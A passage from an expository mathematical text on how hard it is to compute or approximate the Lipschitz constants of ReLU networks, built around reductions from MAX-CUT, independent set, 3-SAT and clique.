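| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | √2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The maximum cut has two edges. No cut contains all three, because a walk around the triangle returns to the group where it started and so must change groups an even number of times. The Lipschitz constant is √2. A step from the origin to (1, 0, −1) attains this constant, since the output rises from 0 to 2 over a distance of √2.

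Setting x3 = 0 gives σ(x1) + σ(x2 − x1) + σ(−x2), the six-wedge network. Fixing x3 removes the third entry of each gradient, which shortens four of the six. The other two, (−1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), have a third entry of zero, so they keep their length and the constant remains √2.

### Scaman and Virmaux's proof

Scaman and Virmaux published the first proof that the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard to compute. It appears in the supplement to their 2018 paper and starts from a different problem, which they take from a handbook of global optimisation: maximise

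(h_1·s)² + (h_2·s)² + … + (h_m·s)²

over all vectors s with entries between 0 and 1. The vectors h_i are given, and the matrix H = Σ h_i h_iᵀ has to have full rank. The sum is convex in each entry of s, so its maximum occurs at a vector of zeros and ones.

They build a network whose first weight matrix M_1 has the h_i as its columns. The second matrix M_2 has ones in its first row and zeros everywhere else, so only the first output does anything. If s is the activation pattern and D is the diagonal matrix with s on its diagonal, the Jacobian M_2 D M_1 has a single nonzero row,

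(h_1·s, h_2·s, …, h_m·s).

The square of its norm is the sum to be maximised. (The supplement omits the square root here, but the next line squares the norm, so the proof is unaffected.) Computing the Lipschitz constant therefore solves the quadratic problem, provided that every pattern s occurs at some input. Every pattern does occur if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which is why H needs full rank.

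In the notation of this section, the h_i are the rows of A and the sum is ‖As‖². All the output weights that matter are 1, so the network in the 2018 proof was already convex, although Scaman and Virmaux do not mention this. MAX-CUT is the special case in which each h_i corresponds to an edge and has one entry equal to 1 and one equal to −1.

The graph networks do not meet the full-rank condition, since the columns of an incidence matrix add up to zero. In the triangle network, the three ReLU inputs also add up to zero, so they can never all be positive. The condition is unnecessary because, by the zonotope identity, activation patterns without a region cannot raise the maximum.

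For a graph with n ≥ 2 vertices, we can also meet the condition by giving each neuron one additional input of its own, with weight 1/n. The weight vectors are then linearly independent, so every pattern occurs. Each active neuron adds 1/n² to ‖As‖², so together they add at most 1/n, which is less than 1. Rounding L(f)² down to a whole number therefore still gives the maximum cut. For the triangle, L(f)² rises from 2 to 2 + 2/9. Computing the constant is thus NP-hard even when all 2ⁿ patterns are known to occur, and the difficulty lies entirely in finding the best one.

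The reduction from MAX-CUT starts from a problem that is easy to picture and gives networks with tiny integer weights. Scaman and Virmaux's construction applies to a much larger family of quadratic problems. Together with the zonotope identity, it shows that computing the ℓ2 constant of a convex network with one hidden layer is the same problem as maximising a convex quadratic form over zeros and ones, given the form's vectors h_i, so an algorithm for either one solves the other.

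### Short proofs exist for only one of the two answers

A cut with k edges is enough to prove that a graph network has a Lipschitz constant of at least √k. For any convex network f with one hidden layer, a vector s of zeros and ones is enough to prove that the Lipschitz constant L(f) is at least t. The checker computes ‖As‖² and compares it with t², which avoids square roots. In general networks, the checker also needs a linear program to confirm that some input produces the pattern s, but in these convex networks the proof is valid even if no input does. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana conclude that deciding whether L(f) is at least t is NP-complete for convex networks with one hidden layer.

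A claim that the constant is at most t concerns all 2ⁿ choices of s. For some graphs, such a claim has a short proof. A graph with m edges has no cut with more than m edges, so L(f) is at most √m, and this bound is exact when the vertices can be split into two groups with every edge running between them. For the triangle, the argument about walking around it rules out a cut with three edges. But unless NP = coNP, some true upper bounds have no short proof. If they all had one, there would be a short proof for every graph that has no cut with k or more edges. Because MAX-CUT is NP-complete, every no-answer to every problem in NP would then have a short proof too.

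Scaman and Virmaux ask whether L(f) ≤ ℓ and state that this problem is NP-hard. Their reduction turns a large maximum of the quadratic problem into a large Lipschitz constant, so a yes to the quadratic question becomes a no to theirs. Their theorem is correct if NP-hardness only means that a fast algorithm for the Lipschitz problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, because an algorithm can reverse its answer. Under the stricter definition, in which a reduction must turn yes into yes, the proof shows that their problem is coNP-hard. It could be NP-hard in the strict sense only if NP = coNP, since a single 0/1 vector is enough to refute a false upper bound for these networks. Froese and colleagues avoid the issue by asking whether the constant is at least a given number.

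The choice of wording doesn't affect running time, but only Scaman and Virmaux's wording matches certification. Unless NP = coNP, a method that always proves the exact constant must produce proofs of more than polynomial length on some networks, no matter how long it searches or how well it guesses.

### A small ball around the origin

Robustness claims usually concern inputs near a given point, so the relevant constant is often the local one on a small ball. For a network without biases and a ball around the origin, this constant is exactly as hard to compute as the global one, because the two are equal. Such a network satisfies f(rx) = r f(x) for every positive r, so shrinking two inputs by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of the difference between their outputs to the distance between them. We can move any pair of inputs into the ball this way, however small its radius. Dewasurendra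 and Jayawardhana use this scaling to extend their hardness result to the unit ball, and the argument holds for networks of any depth and with output weights of any sign.

Every linear region of a network without biases is a cone with its tip at the origin, so every ball around the origin intersects all the regions. Shifting the network to f(x − c), which gives its hidden layer biases −a_i·c, makes the problem equally hard on every ball around any chosen point c.

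At other points, a small radius can make the computation much easier. Neuron i switches between active and inactive at the hyperplane a_i·x = 0, which lies at distance |a_i·x| / ‖a_i‖ from the input x. If the ball is too small to reach any of these hyperplanes, it lies inside one region, and a single gradient gives the local constant. In the triangle network, the ReLUs receive 6, −3 and −3 at the input (3, 0, −3). The nearest hyperplane is 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 away, so the function is linear on the ball of radius 2 around this input. If a larger ball reaches the hyperplanes of only q neurons, the other neurons cannot switch, and at most 2^q patterns need checking.

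### The choice of norm

The zonotope identity holds for every norm if we measure the points of Z in the dual norm. It also has an equivalent form in terms of inputs. Since f(x) is the largest value of z·x, and the dual norm of z is the largest value of z·x over inputs of length at most 1,

L(f) = max f(x) over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

By this formula, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the maximum of a convex function over a ball. Convexity makes a function easy to minimise, because any local minimum is a global one. It does not make the constant easy to compute, because a convex function can have many local maxima on a ball.

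How hard it is to find the maximum depends on the shape of the ball. A convex function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner. The unit ball of the ℓ1 norm is a polytope with 2d corners, which are the points with one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and all others zero. We can therefore compute the ℓ1 constant exactly by evaluating f at each corner and taking the largest output. The unit ball of the ℓ∞ norm is a cube, so the same method works but needs 2^d evaluations. The Euclidean ball has no corners, and the maximum of f may lie anywhere on its surface.

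Froese and colleagues prove the corresponding result for convex networks of any depth, with or without biases. They describe the set of possible gradients and their weighted averages by a polynomial number of linear inequalities, using auxiliary variables. They then solve one linear program for each corner of the unit ball, which takes 2d programs for the ℓ1 constant and 2^d for the ℓ∞ constant. The program for a corner c finds the largest value of c·z over all z in this set. By the definition of the support function, that value is the output at c of the same network with its biases set to zero. A forward pass through this zero-bias network therefore gives the same number as the linear program, but their proof does not use this shortcut.

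For images with 784 pixels, the ℓ1 constant of a convex network takes 1,568 forward passes. The ℓ∞ constant would take about 10^236.

No algorithm can reduce the second number to a polynomial for all convex networks unless P = NP. In a graph network, every entry of As is 0, 1 or −1, so the sum of the absolute entries is again the number of cut edges. The ℓ∞ constant therefore equals the maximum cut. For any p > 1, the ℓp constant is the maximum cut raised to the power 1/q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the same reduction proves that all these constants are NP-hard to compute. Part of this hardness result is much older than the work on neural networks. Das and colleagues credit Bodlaender and co-authors with proving in 1990 that maximising the ℓp norm over a zonotope is NP-hard for every positive integer p. The case p = 1 corresponds to the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, because the gradient is measured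 in the dual norm.

| Norm for input changes | Constant of a graph network | Triangle | Evaluations that suffice for a convex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 2d |
| ℓ2 | square root of the maximum cut | √2 | no finite set of corners |
| ℓ∞ | maximum cut | 2 | 2^d |

The ℓ∞ constant can be computed with 2^d evaluations, about a million for 20 inputs, regardless of the number of neurons. It is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension. The reduction from MAX-CUT cannot show whether the same is true of the ℓ2 constant.

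The ℓ1 constant is easy to compute only because the output weights are nonnegative. If they can have any sign, Froese and colleagues prove that the true constant is NP-hard to compute for every ℓp norm, including ℓ1, even with one hidden layer. The formal ℓ1 constant remains easy to compute, because moving the output weights inside the neurons gives a convex network with the same formal constant, and 2d evaluations of that network suffice. For the staircase with n ramps, the converted network without biases is nσ(x) + nσ(−x). It equals n at both 1 and −1, so the formal constant is n, while the staircase's true constant is 1. For the ℓ1 norm and one hidden layer, the difficulty therefore comes from having to consider only the patterns that some input produces.

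## Approximating the constant within a factor

Scaman and Virmaux proved that the exact constant is NP-hard to compute and concluded that researchers need good approximation algorithms. An upper bound that was never more than 10 per cent too high would be nearly as useful as the exact value, because it would reduce certified radii by less than a tenth. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can provide a similar guarantee depends on the network's depth and the signs of its weights.

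Proving that the Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate within a factor of α requires a reduction with a gap, meaning that the networks it produces have a constant either at least t or below t/α. Such a reduction shows that it is hard both to compute an upper bound within a factor of α and to guarantee finding a region at least 1/α times as steep as the steepest one. Jordan and Dimakis treat these as two optimisation problems, one minimising an upper bound and the other maximising a gradient.

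### One hidden layer with nonnegative output weights

The ℓ2 constant of a graph network is the square root of the maximum cut, so the hardness of approximating MAX-CUT limits how well the constant can be approximated. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, for every δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a cut with k edges from graphs in which every cut has fewer than (16/17 + δ)k. Taking square roots gives a corresponding gap between Lipschitz constants, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor below √(17/16), about 1.03, even for convex networks with one hidden layer.

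For input changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the constant is the maximum cut, so the limit is 17/16. For a general ℓp norm, the limit is (17/16)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This tends to 1 as p approaches 1, which is consistent with the ℓ1 constant of a convex network being exactly computable in polynomial time. Froese and colleagues also credit Shenmaier with a 2018 inapproximability proof for the corresponding zonotope problem, which covers every ℓp norm for input changes except ℓ1.

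A 3 per cent error would hardly matter when certifying a network. Reductions from other quadratic problems raise the ℓ2 hardness limit to √(π/2), about 1.25. A semidefinite relaxation achieves that factor, so a useful guarantee is still possible for these networks.

### Counting an independent set with two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer and weights of both signs, the constant is much harder to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis start from the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. Their network has one input x_i for each of the n vertices, with a value near 1 if vertex i is in the set and near −1 if it is not.

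The first hidden layer passes each input through the function

ψ(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1) − 1,

which equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. The second hidden layer has one neuron for each vertex. If vertex i has d_i neighbours, its neuron receives

I_i(x) = ψ(x_i) − Σ ψ(x_j) − (d_i + 1 − ε),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of i, and ε is a small number such as 1/(n + 2). The output is

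h(x) = Σ σ(I_i(x)) / (d_i + 1).

The threshold in I_i ensures that the active neurons of the second layer always correspond to an independent set. The sum has d_i + 1 terms of the form ψ(x_i) or −ψ(x_j), and none can exceed 1, so it can be greater than d_i + 1 − ε only if every term is greater than 1 − ε. Neuron i is therefore active only when x_i is close to 1 and all the neighbouring inputs are close to −1. Two adjacent vertices cannot both have active neurons, because each would need its own input to be near 1 and the other's to be near −1.

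The slope of ψ is 0 or 1, so the gradient of I_i has at most d_i + 1 nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. Dividing by d_i + 1 makes its ℓ1 norm at most 1. By the triangle inequality, the ℓ1 norm of the whole gradient is at most the number of active neurons, and hence at most the size of the largest independent set.

To reach this value, take a largest independent set and put its inputs slightly below 1 and all others slightly above −1. Every neuron belonging to the set is then active, and every ψ has slope 1. Nothing cancels when the contributions are added. An input in the set has no active neighbours, so it receives only its own positive contribution, while an input outside the set receives only negative ones. The ℓ1 norm therefore equals the number of vertices in the set. On a path of three vertices, where 2 is joined to 1 and 3, the possibilities are:

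| Independent set | Gradient of h | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, −1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (1/2, −1, 1/2) | 2 |

The ℓ1 norm of the gradient gives the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ changes to the input. For ℓ1 changes, the constant depends instead on the largest single entry of the gradient, so Jordan and Dimakis add an input x_(n+1) that feeds into every neuron of the second layer. They also change the thresholds and output weights so that each active neuron adds 1/2 to the slope in the x_(n+1) direction. The constant is then half the size of the largest independent set, and the factor of 1/2 does not affect approximation ratios.

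David Zuckerman proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate maximum independent set within a factor of n^(1−c) for any c > 0. The constant of h always lies between 1 and n, so answering n is within a factor of n, and under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better. Jordan and Dimakis cite Zuckerman's result, but in their theorem they assume the ETH, which is stronger than P ≠ NP.

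They state the factor as N^(1−c), where N is the encoding size of the network, and Froese and colleagues repeat this. The reduction supports that factor if N is the number of inputs, but not if N is the encoding size. The second layer has several nonzero weights for every edge, and the hard graphs must have many edges. In a graph with n vertices and e edges, a greedy algorithm finds an independent set of at least n²/(2e + n) vertices, so a hardness factor near n is possible only if e is close to n². The encoding size is then roughly n² or more, so the factor is at most about the square root of N. A simpler argument makes both versions unnecessary.

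### Zero or not zero

Suppose a network g with one hidden layer has a positive output somewhere if and only if a given formula is satisfiable. Applying one more ReLU to its output gives σ(g(x)), which is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and is not constant if the formula is satisfiable. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and zero otherwise. The same is true of any approximation of the constant within a finite factor, so computing such an approximation is as hard as deciding satisfiability.

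*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved that deciding positivity is hard for networks with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues state what this implies for Lipschitz constants. Their reductions start from graph problems, but a reduction from 3-SAT gives a network short enough to write out.

Give each variable an input x_i, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let b(x) be the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, which four neurons can compute:

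b(x) = σ(−x) + σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1/2) + 2σ(x − 1).

For each condition C in the formula, let t_C(x) be the sum of its three entries, where x_i stands for "variable i is true" and 1 − x_i for "variable i is false". At an assignment of zeros and ones, t_C counts how many entries hold, so C is satisfied if t_C is at least 1. The network is

g(x) = 1 − Σ b(x_i) − Σ σ(1 − t_C(x)),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the conditions.

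At a satisfying assignment both sums are zero and g is 1. Conversely, suppose g(x) > 0 at some input, and round every x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding lowers t_C by at most the sum of the distances b(x_i). Since t_C(x) is at least 1 − σ(1 − t_C(x)), the rounded value of t_C is at least

1 − σ(1 − t_C(x)) − Σ b(x_i) ≥ g(x) > 0.

The rounded value is a whole number, so it is at least 1 and C is satisfied. This holds for every condition, so the rounded input is a satisfying assignment.

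When the formula is satisfiable, the constant of σ(g(x)) is at least 1 in every ℓp norm, because moving one coordinate from a satisfying assignment towards 1/2 raises b at rate 1, and the other terms can only lower g further. Letting the approximation factor grow exponentially with the size of the network does not make the problem easier. Guaranteeing a bound on the absolute error is also hard, because multiplying the output weight by 1,000 makes the constant either zero or at least 1,000.

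The result also holds for every greater depth, because σ(g(x)) is never negative and so further ReLUs leave it unchanged. It holds for the local constant on the box of inputs between 0 and 1 as well, because the box contains all the assignments and the steps towards 1/2.

The number of inputs in this construction grows with the formula, but a single input is enough if depth is unlimited. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses the tent map σ(2x) − 2σ(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Composing n copies gives 2ⁿ linear pieces, enough to encode every assignment of n variables on one line. A reduction from MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable conditions as possible, then shows that the Lipschitz constant is hard to approximate within some constant factor above 1. For deep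 networks with one input, Froese and colleagues rule out even approximation within any finite factor.

### Why one hidden layer is different

The zero-or-nonzero argument needs a second hidden layer for its final ReLU. It has no counterpart with one hidden layer unless P = NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network computes the zero function. Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and only neurons that share a hyperplane can cancel each other's bends. The algorithm groups the neurons by hyperplane, checks that the bends in each group cancel, and then checks that the remaining affine function is zero. Froese and colleagues attribute this test for networks without biases to their own earlier work, and its extension to networks with biases to Stargalla and colleagues.

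The same grouping gives an approximation algorithm with a finite factor, though none of these papers states it. Merge all neurons that share a hyperplane, using σ(−z) = σ(z) − z for those that face opposite ways, and drop the groups that cancel. This leaves an affine function plus m neurons with different hyperplanes. Let v_j be the change in the gradient when an input crosses hyperplane j, and let a be the gradient at any one point off the hyperplanes. The algorithm returns

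U = ‖a‖* + Σ ‖v_j‖*.

Every other region can be reached by crossing each hyperplane at most once, so U is a valid upper bound. The gradients on the two sides of hyperplane j differ by v_j, so at least one of them has norm ‖v_j‖*/2 or more, and ‖v_j‖* is at most 2L(f). Hence U is at most (2m + 1)L(f), for output weights of any sign and for every norm whose dual norm can be computed efficiently. The ratio of U to L(f) can grow with width, since on the staircase with n ramps U is 2n and the true constant is 1.

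When output weights can have both signs, the MAX-CUT limit still applies because convex networks are a special case, but it gives no bound for the ℓ1 norm. Froese and colleagues' reduction covers all ℓp norms but leaves only a narrow gap. Their network adds up T spike functions, and its Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if all T spikes can rise at the same input and at most 8T² − 8 otherwise. The ratio of these bounds is about 1.01 for T = 10 and approaches 1 as T grows. The reduction therefore proves that the exact constant is hard to compute, but it does not rule out any fixed approximation factor above 1.

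The gap is narrow because a single missing spike is enough for a no-answer. A different starting problem widens it. Take m linear equations a_i·x = b_i that need not be consistent, and let S be the largest number of them that one x can satisfy. Rescale the equations so that a_i·v = 1 for all i and some fixed vector v, which is possible for any v that has no a_i·v equal to zero. Let p(z) = σ(z + 1) − 2σ(z) + σ(z − 1), a spike that rises with slope 1 from z = −1 to z = 0, falls back to zero at z = 1, and is zero elsewhere. With one additional input y, define

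h(x, y) = Σ p(M(a_i·x + Ty − b_i)).

1. Spike i is nonzero only if the point x + Tyv satisfies equation i with an error below 1/M. For large enough M, which still takes only polynomially many digits, any equations that can be satisfied this closely together can also be satisfied exactly together. So at most S spikes are nonzero at any input.
2. Each nonzero spike contributes (Ma_i, MT) or its negative to the gradient. If T is much larger than every ‖a_i‖*, the gradient's norm can exceed S·MT by only a tiny percentage.
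3. At y = 0 and an x that satisfies S equations, lowering y slightly puts all S spikes on their rising side. The slope in the direction of y is then exactly S·MT.

The Lipschitz constant divided by MT is therefore almost exactly S, in every ℓp norm. Edoardo Amaldi and Viggo Kann proved in 1995 that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates S within a factor of m^ε, for some fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP. So under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant within a constant factor for networks with one hidden layer and output weights of both signs, even for ℓ1 changes. The best factor achievable in polynomial time is between a small power of the width and roughly twice the width.

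### How far the negative conclusion reaches

Jordan and Dimakis infer from their reduction that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the local constant with "nontrivial provable guarantees". If a guarantee means a factor that holds for every ReLU network, this claim is correct, though stronger than their theorem supports. Their theorem covers the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and factors up to nearly n, while the zero-or-nonzero argument covers all ℓp norms and all finite factors for networks with two or more hidden layers.

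But this argument does not cover convex networks. The function σ(g(x)) takes values between 0 and 1, and a convex function that is bounded above on the whole input space must be constant, so no convex network can replace it. For convex networks of any depth, the ℓ1 constant can be computed exactly in polynomial time, and it also gives guarantees for other norms. The ℓ2 norm of a gradient with d entries lies between its largest absolute entry and √d times that entry, so multiplying the ℓ1 constant by √d gives an upper bound on the ℓ2 constant that is at most √d times too high. This factor is a poor 28 for images with 784 pixels, but no such factor is possible for networks with mixed signs and two hidden layers.

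The hardness of telling zero from nonzero also does not imply that the formal constant is hard to approximate. When the 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, the true constant of σ(g(x)) is zero, but the formal constant is still positive because it includes patterns in which the last neuron is active.

Certified upper bounds remain possible despite the hardness results, because an upper bound is valid however loose it is. The results rule out only a guarantee, for all networks, on how loose the bound can be. The bound may still be tight on a particular network. Jordan and Dimakis suggest at the end of their paper that a polynomial-time relaxation may scale to large networks.

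### The smallest adversarial perturbation

Certification involves another quantity that is hard to approximate, the length of the shortest input change that alters a network's decision at a given input. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this length in the ℓ1 norm within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons, unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons the factor is about 9. According to Froese, Grillo and Skutella, that proof needs networks of unbounded depth.

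This is not a theorem about Lipschitz constants, because the shortest change that alters the decision may be much longer than the certified radius. Suppose the difference between two scores is 1 everywhere except on a short interval, where it rises to 2 with slope 8 and falls back with slope −8. The Lipschitz constant is 8 and the certified radius is 1/8, but no change to the input alters the decision. Even the exact Lipschitz constant can therefore be useless for approximating the shortest adversarial perturbation.

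The 3-SAT network g shows that, even with one hidden layer, the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation can be harder to approximate than the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the sign of g determines the decision and every coordinate of the starting input is 1/2. With at least three variables, g is negative at this input. If the formula is satisfiable, some change of 1/2 in each coordinate makes g positive. If it is unsatisfiable, no change makes g positive, so the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation is infinite. Approximating this length within any finite factor is therefore NP-hard, although the bound U approximates the Lipschitz constant of the same network within a factor of 2m + 1.

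## Networks with few inputs

The reductions from MAX-CUT, independent set and 3-SAT need more inputs as the graph or formula grows, so they do not show that the Lipschitz constant is hard to compute for a network with few inputs, such as one that steers a machine from three sensor readings. For any fixed number of inputs and hidden layers, the constant can be computed in polynomial time by going through all the linear regions, but the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of inputs.

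### Listing the regions

In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, n hyperplanes cut the d-dimensional input space into regions. There are at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d, this bound grows like n^d. A network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 regions, which a laptop can handle.

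For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that works one layer at a time.

1. Start with the whole input space as a single region.
2. Inside each region found so far, the numbers entering the next hidden layer are affine functions of the input, so the neurons of that layer switch along hyperplanes. List the cells into which these hyperplanes cut the space.
3. For each cell, use a linear program to test whether it overlaps the region in a set with nonempty interior. If so, store the overlap as a new region, together with the affine map that the network computes there.
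4. After the last hidden layer, compute the gradient norm on every region and keep the largest.

The linear programs discard activation patterns that no input produces, so the algorithm computes the true constant rather than the formal one. Each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most the order of n^d, so with h hidden layers of width n the algorithm takes n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the encoding size N. For convex networks with one hidden layer, the biases do not affect the constant, so all hyperplanes can pass through the origin and the factor falls from n^d to n^(d−1).

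These powers of n quickly become impractical as d grows. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 166,751 regions with three inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. A fixed-parameter algorithm would avoid this growth by moving d out of the exponent of n. Froese, Grillo and Skutella found such an algorithm for a related problem, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Their algorithm runs in time (d+1)^d times a polynomial. At the COLT conference in 2025, they and Hertrich posed as an open problem whether a fixed-parameter algorithm also exists for Lipschitz constants.

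### Encoding a clique in k + 1 inputs

For networks with output weights of both signs, Froese and colleagues (ICLR 2026; extended preprint released in September) showed that d has to stay in the exponent of the running time, under standard assumptions. Their reduction starts from Multicolored Clique, the problem of finding k pairwise adjacent vertices, one of each colour, in a graph whose vertices have k colours. This problem is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter.

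In the reduction from 3-SAT, each input encodes a choice between true and false. The clique reduction needs fewer inputs because each one encodes a choice among many vertices. Each vertex is labelled with a whole number, and setting input x_c to the label of a vertex of colour c selects that vertex. Two kinds of function then check the selection.

- For each colour c, a node function of x_c is zero except for a spike at every label of that colour. The spike rises from 0 to 1 with slope 8 and falls back at the same rate, so it extends 1/8 to each side.
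- For each pair of colours, an edge function of the two inputs has a spike for every edge between those colours, centred where the two inputs add up to the sum of the edge's labels. It has slope 4 and extends 1/4 to each side. In the plane of the two inputs, each spike is a diagonal stripe.

The edge functions use the sum of two inputs because a neuron in the first hidden layer can respond only to a linear combination of inputs. If the red vertices had labels 1 and 2 and the green ones 3 and 4, the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) would both add up to 5, and an edge between one pair would also count for the other. The labels therefore come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which all sums of two members are different, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21. A Sidon set with m members needs numbers no larger than about m³, so the labels stay short.

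Let f be the sum of all these T = k + k(k−1)/2 functions, none of which exceeds 1. If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, then f equals T at the corresponding labels. Conversely, suppose f(x) > T − 1 at some input, so that every function is positive there. Each x_c then lies within 1/8 of some label, which selects a vertex. For any two colours, the sum of the inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two selected labels. The stripes are centred on different whole numbers and extend only 1/4 to each side, so the edge function can be positive only if an edge joins the two selected vertices. The selected vertices therefore form a clique.

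For example, the red vertices could have labels 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. If edges join 1, 4 and 13 to each other, all six functions equal 1 at the input (1, 4, 13), so f = 6. If edges join 2 to both 8 and 21, but no edge joins 8 to 21, then f = 5 at (2, 8, 21).

The clique now determines the maximum height of f, but the Lipschitz constant depends on slopes. Froese and colleagues add one more input y, which shifts all the others at once:

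h(x, y) = f(x_1 + Ty, …, x_k + Ty).

A node function on one of its slopes changes at rate 8T as y increases. An edge function does too, since its slope is 4 and both of its inputs move. If there is a clique, setting each x_c to 1/16 below the selected label makes all T functions rise, so the slope in the y direction is 8T². Without a clique, at most T − 1 functions are nonzero in any region. Each has a gradient of norm at most 8(T + 1), since the y direction contributes 8T and the other inputs add at most 8. The constant is therefore at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8. For k = 3 we have T = 6, so the constant is at least 288 with a clique and at most 280 without one. The bounds hold in every ℓp norm.

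The factor T in front of y separates the two cases. With a factor of 1, the upper bound for T − 1 functions would be 16(T − 1), which exceeds the 8T that a clique guarantees.

Because the network has only k + 1 inputs, a fixed-parameter algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would yield one for Multicolored Clique. The ETH implies that no algorithm solves Multicolored Clique in time g(k) times |V|^o(k), where |V| is the number of vertices, so no algorithm computes the Lipschitz constant in time g(d) times N^o(d). Region enumeration is therefore optimal under the ETH, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Froese and colleagues leave open whether time n^(cd) is possible for some c below 1. With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons, halving the exponent from d to d/2 would reduce 10^30 steps to 10^15.

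The problem remains hard even with restricted weights, because each neuron in the reduction receives at most three inputs and all weights and biases are of polynomial size.

### The effect of more hidden layers

W[1] is the first class above the fixed-parameter tractable problems in the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, defined using Boolean circuits. A typical problem in W[t] asks whether a circuit can output "true" when exactly k of its inputs are set to "true", where the circuit has bounded depth and every path through it passes at most t gates with more than two inputs. Finding a clique of size k is complete for W[1], and the dominating set problem, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is adjacent to at least one of them, is complete for W[2]. Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before.

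According to the extended preprint, computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. For h ≥ 2, the reduction starts from formulas that alternate between "and" and "or". The k inputs hold the indices of the k true variables, and the first hidden layer decodes them with spikes. Each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. If the values entering a gate lie between 0 and 1 and add up to s, the network computes an "or" as σ(s) − σ(s − 1), which is positive if at least one value is positive. It computes an "and" of m values as σ(s − m + 1) − σ(s − m), which is positive only if all of them are positive.

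It follows from the zero-or-nonzero argument that, with h + 1 hidden layers, approximating the constant within any finite factor is W[h]-hard too.

For each fixed depth, the ETH still gives only a lower bound with an exponent proportional to d, so a higher class does not mean a longer proven running time. However, hardness for a higher class rests on a weaker assumption. If someone found a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique, the proof for one hidden layer would no longer be evidence of hardness, but networks with two hidden layers would remain hard unless dominating set also had such an algorithm.

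### Convex networks

The clique reduction does not cover convex networks, because a spike needs a neuron with a negative output weight. For convex networks, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants are fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension. The complexity for the norms in between, including ℓ2, remained open until August 2026, when three groups released preprints with independent proofs of W[1]-hardness. One of these groups, Das and colleagues, also reports that an automated pipeline of AI agents produced a proof for the ℓ2 norm.

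By the zonotope identity, computing the ℓ2 constant of a convex network with one hidden layer means finding the subset of its weight vectors with the longest sum. A reduction from a graph problem has to enforce constraints such as choosing exactly one of m vertices, but each weight vector can be chosen or left out independently. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana solve this with a selector, a group of vectors whose subset sums are longest exactly when the subset encodes a single choice.

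We take three candidates, (0, 5), (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), which lie on a circle of radius 5. These points and their negatives are the corners of a hexagon. Three consecutive edges are the vectors g_1 = (−3, −1), g_2 = (−1, −1) and g_3 = (4, −8), and the other three are the same vectors reversed. We then start at (0, 5) and add any subset of these three vectors.

| Vectors added | Sum | Squared length | Choice |
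|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 5) | 25 | candidate 1 |
| g_1 | (−3, 4) | 25 | candidate 2 |
| g_1, g_2 | (−4, 3) | 25 | candidate 3 |
| g_1, g_2, g_3 | (0, −5) | 25 | candidate 1, negated |
| g_2, g_3 | (3, −4) | 25 | candidate 2, negated |
| g_3 | (4, −3) | 25 | candidate 3, negated |
| g_2 | (−1, 4) | 17 | none |
| g_1, g_3 | (1, −4) | 17 | none |

Every sum of maximum length corresponds to one candidate or its negative. For m candidates, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use the points ((1−t²)/(1+t²), 2t/(1+t²)) for t = 1, …, m, which lie on the unit circle and have rational coordinates. They prove that the squared length of any sum that is not a corner is at most 1 − 1/(6(m²+1)²) times the maximum.

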